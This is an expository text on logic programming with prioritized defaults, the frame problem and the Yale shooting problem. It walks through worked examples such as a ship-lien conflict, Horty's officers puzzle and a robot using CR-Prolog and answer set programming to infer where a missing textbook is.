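The ranking of the two principles is stated as a fact here, but it could be the conclusion of another default. Horty extends the Nixon case this way, adding a third default that gives priority to the rule about Quakers, a fourth that gives it to the rule about Republicans, and a fifth that ranks the third above the fourth. Only one extension remains, and in it Nixon is a pacifist. Eventually the designer has to state a ranking outright. If two defaults each give priority to the other and nothing ranks them, Brewka's procedure draws no conclusion from either.

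For n rules, the procedure needs on the order of n³ steps. It achieves this by testing rules one at a time, which makes it miss some conclusions. Brewka's example is a ring of four rules:

```
(1) b ← not a        (3) d ← not c
(2) c ← not b        (4) a ← not d
```

The program has two answer sets, {b, d} and {a, c}. A designer who gives rules 1 and 3 priority over rules 2 and 4 presumably wants the first. But neither rule 1 nor rule 3 alone can block both of the rules it conflicts with, so the procedure produces no conclusions. Testing groups of rules would solve this, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of rules.

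A priority can also fail to take effect because of how the lower-ranked rule is written. Suppose the state code appears as "perfected ← possession, not stolen", without the condition "not ¬perfected". Nothing suggests that the ship is stolen, so the procedure applies this rule immediately and concludes that the claim is perfected, even though the federal act has priority. Brewka intends this result, because his procedure uses priorities only to settle conflicts that the rules leave open, and this rule leaves none open because it has no condition that lets the opposite conclusion block it.

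### Priorities in an ordinary program

Brewka had to define a new procedure for programs with priorities. In 1997 Michael Gelfond and Tran Cao Son showed that ordinary answer set programming is enough. The designer describes the defaults as data, and a fixed set of general rules determines when to apply them. *A Framework for Compiling Preferences in Logic Programs* compares these general rules to a meta-interpreter, a program that runs other programs. A simplified version for the ship, leaving out the facts of the case, looks like this:

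```
(1) default(ucc, perfected, possession).
(2) default(sma, neg(perfected), unfiled_ship).
(3) default(lp, prefer(ucc, sma), ucc_newer).
(4) default(ls, prefer(sma, ucc), sma_federal).
(5) holds(prefer(ls, lp)).
(6) holds(C) ← default(D, C, P), holds(P), not defeated(D),
               opposite(C, O), not holds(O).
(7) defeated(D) ← default(D, C, P), opposite(C, O),
                  default(E, O, Q), holds(Q), holds(prefer(E, D)).
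```

Each of the first four lines gives a default's name, its conclusion and its condition. Under rule 6, a default applies if its condition holds, nothing defeats it, and the opposite of its conclusion does not hold. Under rule 7, one default defeats another if its condition holds, it has priority, and it supports the opposite conclusion. A separate list of opposites pairs "perfected" with "neg(perfected)" and the two "prefer" statements with each other.

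The solver finds one answer set. Line 5 and rule 7 defeat lp, so rule 6 applies ls, which gives sma priority over ucc. Rule 7 then defeats ucc, and it follows by rule 6 that the claim is not perfected. Without line 5 there are two answer sets, one for each principle, each with its own priority and verdict. Brewka's procedure would yield no conclusion in that case, but here the designer can choose between a bold and a cautious reading.

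In this method, strict rules and defaults are separate kinds of statement. A few lines of the program specify how to resolve conflicts. *Using Methods of Declarative Logic Programming for Intelligent Information Agents* points out that a designer who wants to resolve them differently needs to change only those lines.

### What a preferred answer set should satisfy

With so many possible methods, it helps to have a test that does not depend on any of them. Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter offered one in *Preferred answer sets for extended logic programs* (1999), where they argue that many earlier approaches fail on intuitive examples. They propose two principles:

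- Suppose two answer sets result from applying the same rules except for one, with rule r applied in the first and rule s in the second. If r has priority over s, the second answer set is not preferred.
- Adding a rule whose condition does not hold in a preferred answer set does not stop that answer set from being preferred.

The two candidate answer sets in the ship case differ only in which of the two laws they apply. Once the federal act has priority, the first principle implies that the answer set with the perfected claim is not preferred. The second principle implies that adding a rule about aircraft, however high its priority, cannot change the conclusion about a ship.

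Brewka and Eiter's method tests each answer set. It discards the rules whose ordinary conditions do not hold in that set and deletes those conditions from the others. It then goes through the remaining rules from the highest priority to the lowest, applying each unless an earlier conclusion blocks it. If this produces the same set, the answer set is preferred.

Some programs, such as the badly written state code, have answer sets but none that passes the test. The code's only answer set contains "perfected", but the test applies the federal act first and gets "¬perfected". Brewka and Eiter therefore also define a weaker notion, under which every program with an answer set has a preferred one. The stricter notion is probably more useful during development, because when no answer set passes, the designer learns that the priorities and the rules do not fit together.

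### Three officers and a window

The methods so far agree about the ship, but a puzzle of Horty's shows that they can disagree in other cases. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017) use it to compare three procedures in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*. The Captain has ordered Corporal O'Reilly to turn the heating on in winter. The Major has ordered him to keep the window shut in winter. The Colonel has ordered him to keep the window open whenever the heating is on. It is winter, the Colonel outranks the Major, and the Major outranks the Captain.

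The procedure that Liao and colleagues call *Greedy* repeatedly applies the highest-ranking order whose condition already holds, provided that this causes no contradiction. At the start only the Captain's and the Major's orders apply, because nobody has turned the heating on. The Major ranks higher, so the window stays shut. The procedure then applies the Captain's order, and the heating is turned on. This triggers the Colonel's order to open the window, but the procedure does not apply it, because that would contradict the earlier conclusion that the window stays shut.

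*Reduction*, which Liao and colleagues earlier called the Brewka-Eiter construction, starts by guessing the outcome. If the guess is that the heating is on and the window is open, the conditions of all three orders hold, so the procedure deletes the conditions and applies the orders by rank. The Colonel's order opens the window, which blocks the Major's, and the Captain's turns the heating on. The result matches the guess. If the guess is that the heating is on and the window is shut, the same three orders apply and the window again ends up open, so the guess fails.

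*Optimization*, which comes from Jörg Hansen's work, looks for a set of orders that the corporal can obey together. It goes down the ranks and keeps each order unless it would conflict with those already kept. It keeps the Colonel's order, which requires nothing while the heating is off, and then the Major's. Adding the Captain's order would turn the heating on and require the window to be both open and shut, so the procedure drops it. The corporal then only has to keep the window shut.

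| Procedure | Heating | Window | Whose order is not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | on | shut | the Colonel's |
| Reduction | on | open | the Major's |
| Optimization | no instruction | shut | the Captain's |

All three procedures use the same orders and ranking, but each gives up a different officer's order. They disagree because the highest-ranking order applies only once the lowest-ranking one is followed. Greedy compares orders as they become applicable, so it never compares the Colonel's order with the Major's. Reduction compares them as if all the conditions in the final outcome held from the start. Optimization accounts for what an order would trigger later and gives up the Captain's order to prevent the conflict.

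The simplified Gelfond-Son program gives the same answer as Reduction, because the heating is on, which makes the Colonel's order applicable, and rule 7 then defeats the Major's. Brewka's procedure also gives an answer in which the window is open. Greedy's answer violates Brewka and Eiter's first principle, because it and Reduction's answer both apply the Captain's order and differ only in that Greedy's applies the Major's order and Reduction's applies the Colonel's. If the orders are written as ordinary defaults, Optimization's answer is not an answer set, because nothing blocks the Captain's order.

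Liao and colleagues also describe the disagreement in terms of arguments. The argument for opening the window has two steps, from winter to heating (rank 1) and from heating to an open window (rank 3). The argument for keeping it shut has one step, of rank 2. The argument for keeping it shut wins if an argument is as strong as its *weakest link* (2 against 1), and the argument for opening it wins if an argument is as strong as its *last link* (3 against 2). They prove that, when no two rules have the same rank and arguments are selected in a standard way, Greedy always corresponds to the weakest link and Reduction to the last link. To reproduce Optimization, they have to add that any argument using a discarded order fails.

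The right procedure depends on what the ranks measure. If they measure the reliability of evidence, the weakest link seems the better choice, since a conclusion drawn from a doubtful report is doubtful even when the inference is sound. The last link often fits law better, because a federal rule about ships does not lose its authority when a lesser rule determines that the vessel counts as a ship. Optimization has an obvious appeal for a corporal who wants to offend the most senior officers as little as possible.

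Another pair of examples from Horty makes the same point without a chain of rules. In both, the lowest-ranked of three people supports P, the middle one supports not-P, and the highest says to disregard the middle one. If they are officers, the Colonel has cancelled the Major's order, so the Captain's order to do P stands. If they are mathematicians ranked by reliability, and the best says the second is too unreliable to trust, nobody should believe the third either. The right conclusions differ even though the formal rules and their order are identical. Horty's logic gives the right conclusion for the officers. To get the right one for the mathematicians, the designer has to add a statement that disregarding a default means also disregarding every default ranked below it.

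### Writing priorities

Writing "a has priority over b" is therefore not enough to determine what the agent will conclude. Schaub and Wang observe that, for logic programs, "there is no homogeneous account of preference". The choice of procedure is part of what the priorities mean, so the designer should record it alongside them. In *Defeasibility in Answer Set Programs with Defaults and Argumentation Rules*, Wan, Kifer and Grosof make this explicit by putting the conditions for defeating a rule into a separate set of axioms. They treat these axioms as part of the semantics, and the axioms can vary with the application and the user's intent.

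Ranking every rule does not guarantee a single answer either. One of Liao and colleagues' examples, restated as orders about the heating, has four rules, from lowest to highest rank: in winter, turn the heating on; in winter, turn it off; if it is on, open the window; if the window is open, turn the heating on. Greedy leaves the heating off. Reduction allows two outcomes, one with the heating off and one with the heating on and the window open. In the second, the top-ranked rule supports having the heating on because the window is open, but the window is open only because the heating is already on.

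The ship case avoids these difficulties because both laws apply directly to the known facts. Once the federal act has priority over the state code, Greedy, Reduction and Optimization all yield the result that the claim is not perfected. Priorities need the most testing when a high-ranking rule depends on the conclusion of a lower-ranking one. In those cases, the designer can work out the intended result by hand, as for the corporal, and check whether the solver returns it.

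## The gun left loaded: defaults about what stays the same

The ship, the penguin and the cookbook stay as they are while an agent reasons about them. An agent that acts also has to predict the state of the world afterwards, and most of what it predicts is that things will stay the same. When the robot carries the textbook to the office, the cups stay in the kitchen and the other books stay on their shelves.

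Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* gives a small example. Alice is in a room, Bob is not, and Bob enters. Given the rule that anyone who enters the room is then in it, we can conclude in classical logic that Bob is in the room. We can't conclude that Alice is still there, because none of the premises covers where she is after Bob enters. The designer could add an axiom that Alice stays where she is when Bob enters, but would need a similar axiom for almost every pair of an action and a property. With 50 actions and 200 properties, that means nearly 10,000 axioms. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes identified the problem of describing a changing world without listing everything that each action leaves unchanged, and called it the *frame problem*.

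The obvious answer is *inertia*, the default that a property keeps its value unless something changes it. Baral and Gelfond (2005) treat every rule about the effect of an action as an exception to this default. Inertia is a simple idea, but the first attempts to formalise it gave wrong results.

### Load, wait, shoot

*Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) describes the best-known failure, called the Yale shooting problem because both authors worked at Yale. A man, whom later authors call Fred, is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots him. Anyone who hears the story expects Fred to die.

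Hanks and McDermott wrote the story in the style of McCarthy's abnormality theories. In slightly simplified form, their axioms are:

```
(1) holds(alive, s0)
(2) holds(loaded, result(load, s))
(3) holds(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ ¬holds(alive, result(shoot, s))
(4) holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) → holds(f, result(e, s))
```

Here result(e, s) is the situation that follows when event e happens in situation s, and ab(f, e, s) means that property f is abnormal with respect to that event, so it may stop holding. The arrow is the "if ... then" of classical logic. Axiom 4 expresses inertia and replaces the thousands of separate axioms. Circumscription minimises abnormalities, which is supposed to ensure that everything persists unless the axioms force a change.

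Call the situations after loading, waiting and shooting s1, s2 and s3. Every story that satisfies the axioms contains at least one abnormality. By axiom 2 the gun is loaded in s1. If it is still loaded in s2, axiom 3 makes Fred's being alive abnormal with respect to the shot. If it is no longer loaded in s2, then by axiom 4 its being loaded was abnormal with respect to waiting. Each possibility gives a story with exactly one abnormality:

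| | s1, after loading | s2, after waiting | s3, after shooting | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended story | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, loaded | ab(alive, shoot, s2) |
| Unintended story | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded | alive, unloaded | ab(loaded, wait, s1) |

Circumscription discards a story only if another story has only some of its abnormalities and no others. Here each story has one abnormality, and the two are different, so both stories survive. Counting abnormalities would not help, because the stories tie. The agent can conclude only what is true in both stories, so it can infer that Fred is alive until the shot but not whether he survives it.

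The unintended story comes from working backwards. If we first assume that the shot is normal, Fred survives it, so by axiom 3 the gun cannot have been loaded in s2. But it was loaded in s1, so something abnormal must have happened during the wait. If we work forwards instead, we first assume that the wait is normal, and the shot must then be abnormal. Circumscription does not rank either direction above the other.

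Reiter's default logic gives the same result if a default that events are normal replaces circumscription, with two extensions, as there were for Nixon. Hanks and McDermott saw nothing wrong with two extensions for Nixon, since it is hard to imagine what else the logic could conclude about him. They found the gun more surprising, because there is only one default and it conflicts with itself. Applying it to the wait leads to Fred's death, while applying it to the shot leads to the gun becoming unloaded. They concluded that the existing non-monotonic logics were inherently unable to represent this kind of reasoning.

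### Preferring later changes

One way to choose between the stories is to prioritise the defaults by time. *Chronological minimisation*, named after a term of Yoav Shoham's, applies the assumption of normality to earlier events first, so abnormalities occur as late as possible.

Kautz, in *The Logic of Persistence*, defines such a preference by comparing two stories at the first moment when different properties stop holding in them. One story is better if the properties that stop holding in it at that moment are a proper subset of those that stop holding in the other. Later moments do not count. In the Yale example, the stories first differ during the wait, when the gun becomes unloaded in one and nothing changes in the other. The story in which the gun stays loaded is therefore better, whatever the shot does to Fred.

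Hanks and McDermott objected to repairs of this kind because somebody had to work out the preference for earlier normality by thinking about time, and the logic only recorded the result. They wrote, "The real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion." This is a fair complaint about how much the logic explains, but it does not show that the criterion gives wrong answers.

Kautz gave an example in which chronological minimisation leads to an unwarranted conclusion. He leaves his car in the car park in the morning and infers from his office that it is still there. At time 1000 he looks out of the window and sees that it has gone. If he parked at time 1, the car could have disappeared at any of the 999 moments from 2 to 1000. Chronological minimisation selects the last of these, so he has to conclude that the car vanished just before he looked, even though a thief could equally well have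 taken it five minutes after he parked.

Ordinary minimisation, which failed for the gun, handles the car correctly. Each of the 999 stories contains a single, different change, so minimisation keeps them all, and the agent concludes only that the car disappeared at some point. Priority by time removes the unwanted ambiguity about the gun, but it also removes the ambiguity about when the car disappeared, which should remain.

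### Changes need causes

Kautz called for a richer theory of causation, and suggested that ordering changes by time often works because causes come before their effects. Turner (1998), in *Causal Action Theories and Satisfiability Planning*, develops such a theory from the principle that "things change only when they're made to". Every fact in a new situation must have a cause, and persistence from the previous situation counts as one. A fact that stays the same therefore needs no further explanation, but a change needs an action or a law to cause it. The shot causes Fred's death, but nothing in the story causes the gun to become unloaded, so it doesn't matter how many other abnormalities unloading it would avoid.

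In default logic, Turner's inertia default for a property f and a time t is:

```
holds(f, t) : holds(f, t+1) / holds(f, t+1)
```

If a fact f holds now, and it is consistent to assume that f holds at the next moment, then by default f holds at the next moment. Reiter had proposed almost the same default when he introduced default logic. As Lifschitz recounts, Hanks and McDermott instead tested a default that minimised abnormality. After their paper, however, many researchers doubted that any version of default logic could solve the frame problem.

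Reiter's default works only with the right rules for the effects of actions. Suppose the designer writes the effect of the shot as a classical implication, "if the gun is loaded at time 2, Fred is not alive at time 3". The agent can use inertia to conclude that Fred, who is alive at time 2, is still alive at time 3. From this and the implication, the agent then concludes that the gun was not loaded at time 2, which blocks the default that the gun stays loaded. This brings back the unintended story even though the inertia default is correct.

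This cannot happen if the designer writes the effect as an inference rule from "the gun is loaded at time 2" to "Fred is not alive at time 3", because an inference rule works only from its condition to its conclusion. Lifschitz (2002), in *Answer set programming and plan generation*, notes that the restricted language of logic programs is an advantage here, because it cannot express the problematic implication as a rule.

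In 1988 Morris published a repair that removes the unintended story but keeps the implication. Turner finds that it correctly predicts Fred's death, but that it also lets one conclude that the gun was unloaded at the beginning, which nobody had said. This is because the axioms also cover what would happen if somebody fired at once. By default Fred would survive that shot, and it then follows from the implication that the gun was not loaded.

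Causal relations outside the example also run in one direction. Turner points out that killing Fred stops him from walking, but making him walk would not bring him back to life. "If Fred is walking, he is alive" is true in every situation, but written as a classical implication, it does not distinguish cause from effect.

### The inertia rule, step by step

Answer set programming needs two inertia rules, one for properties that hold and one for properties that do not. In this program, F stands for any property and T for any of the times 0, 1 and 2:

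```
(1) holds(alive, 0).
(2) ¬holds(loaded, 0).
(3) occurs(load, 0).  occurs(wait, 1).  occurs(shoot, 2).
(4) holds(loaded, T+1) ← occurs(load, T).
(5) ¬holds(alive, T+1) ← occurs(shoot, T), holds(loaded, T).
(6) holds(F, T+1)  ← holds(F, T), not ¬holds(F, T+1).
(7) ¬holds(F, T+1) ← ¬holds(F, T), not holds(F, T+1).
```

Rule 6 is Turner's inertia default in answer set programming notation. Balduccini and Gelfond (2003), in *Logic Programs with Consistency-Restoring Rules*, attribute the simplicity of such rules to default negation. The program has no rule about the effects of waiting and does not need one.

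1. *Loading.* Rule 4 makes the gun loaded at time 1. This blocks rule 7, which would otherwise have kept the gun unloaded. By rule 6, Fred stays alive.
2. *Waiting.* Rule 6 applies to both properties, so at time 2 Fred is alive and the gun is loaded.
3. *Shooting.* The gun is loaded at time 2, so by rule 5 Fred is not alive at time 3. This blocks rule 6 for Fred. Rule 6 still applies to the gun, which stays loaded because the example has no rule about using up the bullet.

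This is the program's only answer set. The other story, in which the gun is unloaded at time 2 and Fred survives, fails the test for answer sets. Since this candidate contains ¬holds(loaded, 2), the test deletes the instance of rule 6 that would have kept the gun loaded. The candidate still needs a rule that derives ¬holds(loaded, 2). Only rule 7 could do so, but it requires the gun to be unloaded at time 1, and rule 4 makes it loaded then. No rule supports the unloading, so the candidate fails for the same reason as the unsupported belief that something had blocked the library default.

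A limitation of the inertia rule is that it never weakens over time. Hanks and McDermott remark that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. The same applies to a robot that saw a book on a shelf a year ago. If the chance that somebody moves the book for good is 1 in 1,000 each day, the probability that it is still there after a year is about 0.69. The designer can add an exception for old observations, but choosing the cut-off requires at least a rough idea of how often books move.

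### Effects of effects

Classical logic can also handle the gun without defaults. For each property, the designer adds an axiom that lists every action that can change it, such as "if the gun stops being loaded, somebody has unloaded it". Nobody in the story unloads the gun, so it stays loaded. Researchers call these *explanation closure* axioms, and in simple cases a program can generate them from the rules about effects.

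This alternative may well be the better choice for a small, fixed set of actions, but it becomes difficult when actions have indirect effects. Lifschitz describes a model of the Reaction Control System, which manoeuvred the Space Shuttle in orbit. In the model, flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position. A separate rule connects the switch to a valve, provided the valve works and is not stuck, and another connects open valves to the pressure in a propulsion tank. The designer therefore does not have to list everything that flipping a switch might change.

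Explanation closure does not extend easily to such chains. According to Lifschitz, this is why the RCS Advisor, a program that checked whether the shuttle could still manoeuvre after several faults, used the inertia default and an answer set solver instead. The textbook's smaller example needs the same kind of rule. If the robot moves the book to the office, the rule that a book is in only one place implies that the book is no longer in the library, and that conclusion blocks the inertia default.

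### A conflict that needed no priority

The inertia rule does not handle the stolen car automatically. If the designer enters "the car is not in the car park at time 1000" as a fact, rule 6 keeps the car in the car park until time 999, and the fact blocks the last step. The program reaches the same unreasonable conclusion as chronological minimisation, because the fact alone supports the change, with no event needed to cause it.

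Balduccini and Gelfond avoid this by treating later observations as checks. The program rejects any answer set that does not predict what the agent saw. Inertia predicts that the car is still there, so without a further event the program has no answer set. If the designer then allows for an unobserved theft at any time when the car is there, the program has 999 answer sets, one for each possible time of the theft, and no reason to prefer the latest. Such checks also let an agent reason back to an earlier state, as the robot of Sridharan and colleagues does when it concludes that the book was never in the main library.

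Neither the gun example nor the car example needs priorities based on time. The two laws about the ship give opposite answers, so somebody has to rank them. Waiting and shooting do not conflict in this way, because the shot is fatal when the gun stays loaded. They conflicted in Hanks and McDermott's version only because the agent could assume that Fred survived and reason backwards from the effect of the shot to infer that the gun was no longer loaded. When a program has an unexpected answer set, it is therefore worth tracing which rules produced it before ranking any of them. If a badly written rule caused the conflict, a priority that fixes one example may still give wrong answers in others.

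## The missing textbook: a ranked list of places in a robot's program

A robot that has to fetch a textbook needs priorities and inertia. Priorities give it a first guess about where the book is, and inertia connects that guess with what the robot sees when it gets there. Sridharan and colleagues designed their robot architecture, REBA ("refinement-based architecture"), so that the robot uses one set of rules to make the guess, plan with it and replace it if it is wrong.

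### A logician and a statistician

Sridharan and colleagues describe REBA as a conversation between a logician and a statistician, with a controller that carries messages between them. The logician is an ASP program that describes the building at the level of whole rooms. It covers the four rooms, the robot, and objects such as textbooks and cups. The robot's three actions are moving to a neighbouring place, grasping an object and putting an object down. It can grasp only objects in the same place as itself, and whatever it holds moves with it.

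The statistician carries out the logician's plan one action at a time. It divides each room into a grid of cells. In one example, the robot tries ten times to move to the next cell. It arrives eight times, stays put once and ends up in a third cell once, so these outcomes get the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. From such trials the controller builds a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a probabilistic model for choosing actions when neither sensing nor acting is reliable. The model assigns a degree of belief to every combination of cells the robot and the book could occupy, and updates these degrees by Bayes' rule after each movement or camera test.

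The main reason for dividing the work is the number of combinations. If each of the four rooms has four cells, the robot and one book can occupy 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of cells, plus 16 more when the robot is holding the book. Within a single room the total is 16 + 4 = 20. According to Sridharan and colleagues, the best solvers for problems of this type can handle a few hundred states, so one book in the whole building is near the limit and a second goes far beyond it. The controller therefore includes only the cells and objects that matter for the current action, which Sridharan and colleagues call zooming. For a move from the office to the kitchen, it leaves out the textbook unless the robot is carrying it.

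When the statistician has finished, the controller translates the result back into rooms. The result for each cell is true, false or undetermined. If the robot has found the book in any cell of the library, the controller concludes that the book is in the library. It concludes that the book is not there only if the result for every cell is false. In that case it adds "not in the main library" to the logician's records, with the number of the step, but leaves out the remaining probability that the camera missed the book. The lottery case deals with how large that probability may be.

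### Three defaults and two preferences

The logician keeps a *history* of what the robot has done and seen at each step. REBA adds another kind of entry, the *initial-state default*, which says what is typically true at step 0, before the robot has done anything. There are three for textbooks, each with a name, and two statements that rank them:

```
initial default d1(X): loc(X) = main_library if textbook(X)
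initial default d2(X): loc(X) = aux_library  if textbook(X)
initial default d3(X): loc(X) = office       if textbook(X)
prefer(d1(X), d2(X))
prefer(d2(X), d3(X))
```

Here loc(X) is the location of textbook X. The statement prefer(d1(X), d2(X)) means that d1 has priority over d2 whenever applying both defaults would cause a contradiction. Applying any two of these three defaults would cause one.

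Sridharan and colleagues state the third default in words as "if a textbook is checked out, it can usually be found in the office". The formal version leaves out the condition about loans and makes the office the third place on the list, so a robot that learned from the records that the book was on loan would still go to the main library first. To make use of the records, the designer would have to add a default for books on loan and rank it above d1.

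*KR3* (Zhang, Gelfond and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the design, writes the order into the conditions of the defaults. Its second default applies only to a textbook that is not in the main library, and its third only to one that is in neither library. This works well for three places, but each default has to list every place ranked above it. A list of ten places needs 45 such conditions, compared with nine "prefer" statements, and adding a place at the top means editing every default below it.

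### The translation into CR-Prolog

To compute with these statements, REBA translates them into CR-Prolog, which extends ASP with one new kind of rule. In the simplified notation below, X is a textbook, P and Q are places, T is a step, and D, E and F are defaults.

```
(1)  in(X, main_library, 0) ← textbook(X), not ab(d1(X)).
(2)  ab(d1(X)) ←+ textbook(X).
(3)  ab(E) ← prefer(D, E), condition(D), not ab(D).
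(4)  prefer(D, F) ← prefer(D, E), prefer(E, F).
(5)  in(X, P, 0)  ← seen(X, P, 0).
(6)  ¬in(X, P, 0) ← not_found(X, P, 0).
(7)  ← in(X, P, T), not_found(X, P, T).
(8)  ¬in(X, P, T) ← in(X, Q, T), P ≠ Q.
(9)  placed(X) ← textbook(X), not ab(d1(X)).
(10) in(X, main_library, 0) or in(X, aux_library, 0) or
     in(X, office, 0) or in(X, kitchen, 0) ← textbook(X), not placed(X).
```

Rules 1, 2 and 9 have copies for d2 and d3. The program also contains the inertia rule from the previous case.

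Rule 1 is the default, which puts the textbook in the main library unless d1 is abnormal for that book. The abnormality predicate works as it did for cookbooks.

The plus sign in rule 2 marks the new kind of rule, a *consistency-restoring rule*, or CR rule, which the solver may use only when the program has no answer set without it. Rule 2 lets the solver assume that the book is an exception to d1.

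Rule 3 applies the ranking. If D has priority over E, D's condition holds, and D is not abnormal, then E is abnormal and does not apply. The requirement that D's condition holds matters once the defaults cover different kinds of book. For example, a designer could write Sridharan's exception for cookbooks as another default ranked above d1. For a book that is not a cookbook, that default's condition is false, so it would not block the others.

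Rule 4 makes the ranking transitive, so d1 blocks d3 directly. The program needs this even when the robot has seen nothing. If d1 applies, rule 3 makes d2 abnormal, and an abnormal d2 can no longer block d3. Without rule 4, d3 would put the book in the office while d1 put it in the main library. The solver would then have to resolve the contradiction with a CR rule, and it could equally well give up d3 or d1. That would leave two answer sets, one with the book in the main library and one with the book in the auxiliary library.

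Rules 5 and 6 turn observations at step 0 into facts. Observations at later steps only act as checks, which Sridharan and colleagues call the reality check. Rule 7 has nothing before the arrow, so it is a *constraint*, a rule that rejects any answer set in which its conditions hold. Here it rejects any answer set that puts the book where the robot has failed to find it. The published check covers only the case in which the robot sees the book somewhere other than the predicted place, so a program for the histories below also needs a constraint like rule 7.

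Rule 8 limits each book to one place. If no default applies to a book, rules 9 and 10 let the solver choose any of the four places.

### Exceptions as a last resort

ASP programs ordinarily handle an exception by stating it, as the rule "cookbooks are abnormal" did. This is impossible when nobody knows about the exception in advance and only its consequences reveal it. *SPARC* (Balai, Gelfond and Zhang, 2013), which introduces the version of CR-Prolog that REBA uses, gives a small example of such an *indirect exception*. Members of a class normally have property p, and whatever has p also has q. The agent learns that a belongs to the class but does not have q. In plain ASP, the default still implies that a has p, and therefore q. This contradicts what the agent learned, so the program has no answer set.

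A person would conclude that a must be an exception to the default. Balai and colleagues formulate this reasoning as the Contingency Axiom: any member of the class may be an exception, but this is so rare that one should ignore it whenever possible. A CR rule expresses both parts of this axiom.

In their version, the CR rule concludes that *a* does not have *p*, so *a* is a strong exception. Rule 2 above creates a weak exception, because it concludes only that the default is abnormal. The robot cannot conclude from rule 2 alone that the book is outside the main library. It can do so once another default has put the book somewhere else.

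Rule 1 also leaves out the condition "not ¬in(X, main_library, 0)", which a default usually includes. Sridharan and colleagues describe this as a simplified encoding, but the ranking depends on the simplification. Suppose rule 1 had the condition and the robot knew from the start that the book was not in the main library. The condition would stop rule 1 without making d1 abnormal. By rule 3, d1 would still block d2 and d3, and by rule 9 the book would still count as placed. The program would have an answer set in which the book was nowhere. Leaving the condition out produces a contradiction, which the solver has to resolve by marking d1 as abnormal, so that d1 no longer blocks d2.

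### Five histories

Sridharan and colleagues test the rules on five histories with the same three defaults and different observations.

| History | Not found at step 0 | Not found at step 1 | Exceptions assumed | Believed location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H_a | – | – | none | main library |
| H_b | main library | – | d1 | auxiliary library |
| H_c | main library, auxiliary library | – | d1, d2 | office |
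| H_d | – | main library | d1 | auxiliary library |
| H_e | – | main library, auxiliary library, office | d1, d2, d3 | kitchen |

In H_a the robot has seen nothing. Rule 1 puts the book in the main library, rule 3 blocks the other two defaults, and the solver does not need a CR rule.

In H_b the robot knows at step 0 that the book is not in the main library. Rule 6 turns this into a fact that contradicts rule 1, so the solver assumes an exception to d1. Nothing blocks d2 any longer, so the book is in the auxiliary library by default, and d2 now blocks d3 by rule 3. The same process happens in H_c, one place further down the list.

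H_d contains nearly the same observation as H_b, but the robot makes it at step 1, and the program has to reason backwards:

1. Rule 1 puts the book in the main library at step 0.
2. No action takes place between the two steps, so by inertia the book is still in the main library at step 1.
3. The robot did not find it there at step 1, so rule 7 rejects this answer set. The ordinary rules have no other.
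4. The solver assumes an exception to d1. Now d2 applies, and the book was in the auxiliary library at step 0.
5. By inertia it is in the auxiliary library at step 1 as well, which agrees with the observation.

The observation is about step 1, but the program first changes its belief about step 0. This works only because the program uses later observations as checks on its conclusions. If it had accepted "not in the main library at step 1" as a fact, that fact would have blocked inertia, as it did for the stolen car, and the program would have concluded that the book left the library between the two steps for no reason.

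The same reasoning applies when an action fails to have its expected effect. Sridharan and colleagues give a short example that uses only letters, which can be illustrated with a door. By default, a door is unlocked, and pushing an unlocked door opens it. If the robot pushes the door and it stays shut, the solver concludes that the door was an exception to the default and had been locked from the beginning.

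The program for H_d contains no unobserved actions, so it excludes the other possible explanation, that somebody moved the book. A designer could add a CR rule that allows somebody to move the book without the robot noticing. H_d would then have four equally simple explanations: the book was in the auxiliary library all along, or somebody moved it from the main library to the auxiliary library, the office or the kitchen. The robot could no longer conclude that it should look in the auxiliary library. The clear answer in H_d therefore depends on assuming that nobody else moves books while the robot is at work.

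In H_e the robot has ruled out all three default places by step 1. The solver has to assume all three exceptions, because with only one or two, the next default on the list applies and puts the book in a place the robot has ruled out. Rule 9 and its copies then no longer apply, so rule 10 lets the solver choose among the four places. Rule 7 rejects the three default places, since inertia would keep the book there until step 1, and only the kitchen is left.

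The program has no default that places textbooks in the kitchen. The robot believes the textbook is there only because the building has no other room. If the building also had a bindery, H_e would have two answer sets, and the program would give the robot no reason to try one room before the other.

The formal definition of rule 10 is slightly narrower than the version Sridharan and colleagues use in this example. It limits the choice to places that no default mentions, which here leaves only the kitchen from the start. The result for H_e is the same, but the narrower version would fail if the designer added a default that cookbooks are in the kitchen. Every place would then appear in some default, so rule 10 would have no places to choose from and H_e would have no answer set. The wider version is therefore safer to copy.

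### Choosing the smallest set of exceptions

The solver can resolve the contradiction in H_d in more than one way. It could assume exceptions to both d1 and d2, and the book would be in the office, where the robot has not looked. No observation rules this out, but CR-Prolog does, because it requires the solver to use as few CR rules as possible. Balai and colleagues define an *abductive support* as a smallest set of CR rules that gives the program an answer set when the solver treats them as ordinary rules. The answer sets of the whole program are those that come from an abductive support. The only abductive support for H_d consists of the CR rule for the exception to d1.

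For a single textbook, the robot therefore works down the list and stops at the first place that its observations do not exclude. Counting CR rules matters more when one assumption can explain several observations. Suppose the designer adds a CR rule by which decorators may have emptied the main library, which would make every textbook an exception to d1. If the robot fails to find one textbook, "this book is an exception" and "decorators emptied the library" each take one CR rule, so both explanations remain. If it fails to find two, separate exceptions take two CR rules, while the decorator explanation still takes one. The solver then keeps only the decorator explanation, and the robot stops expecting any textbook in the main library, although two missing books seem rather weak evidence for that.

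*Language ASP{f} with Arithmetic Expressions and Consistency-Restoring Rules* (2013) uses a more cautious definition, in which a set of CR rules is acceptable if no smaller part of it would be enough. Under this definition, both explanations remain acceptable however many books are missing. The two definitions agree on all five histories above, because every set of exceptions that works for a history includes the one in the table. Counting exceptions treats them all as equally surprising. The full version of CR-Prolog lets the designer correct this without probabilities by ranking the CR rules, for example so that the solver considers decorators only if it has no other explanation.

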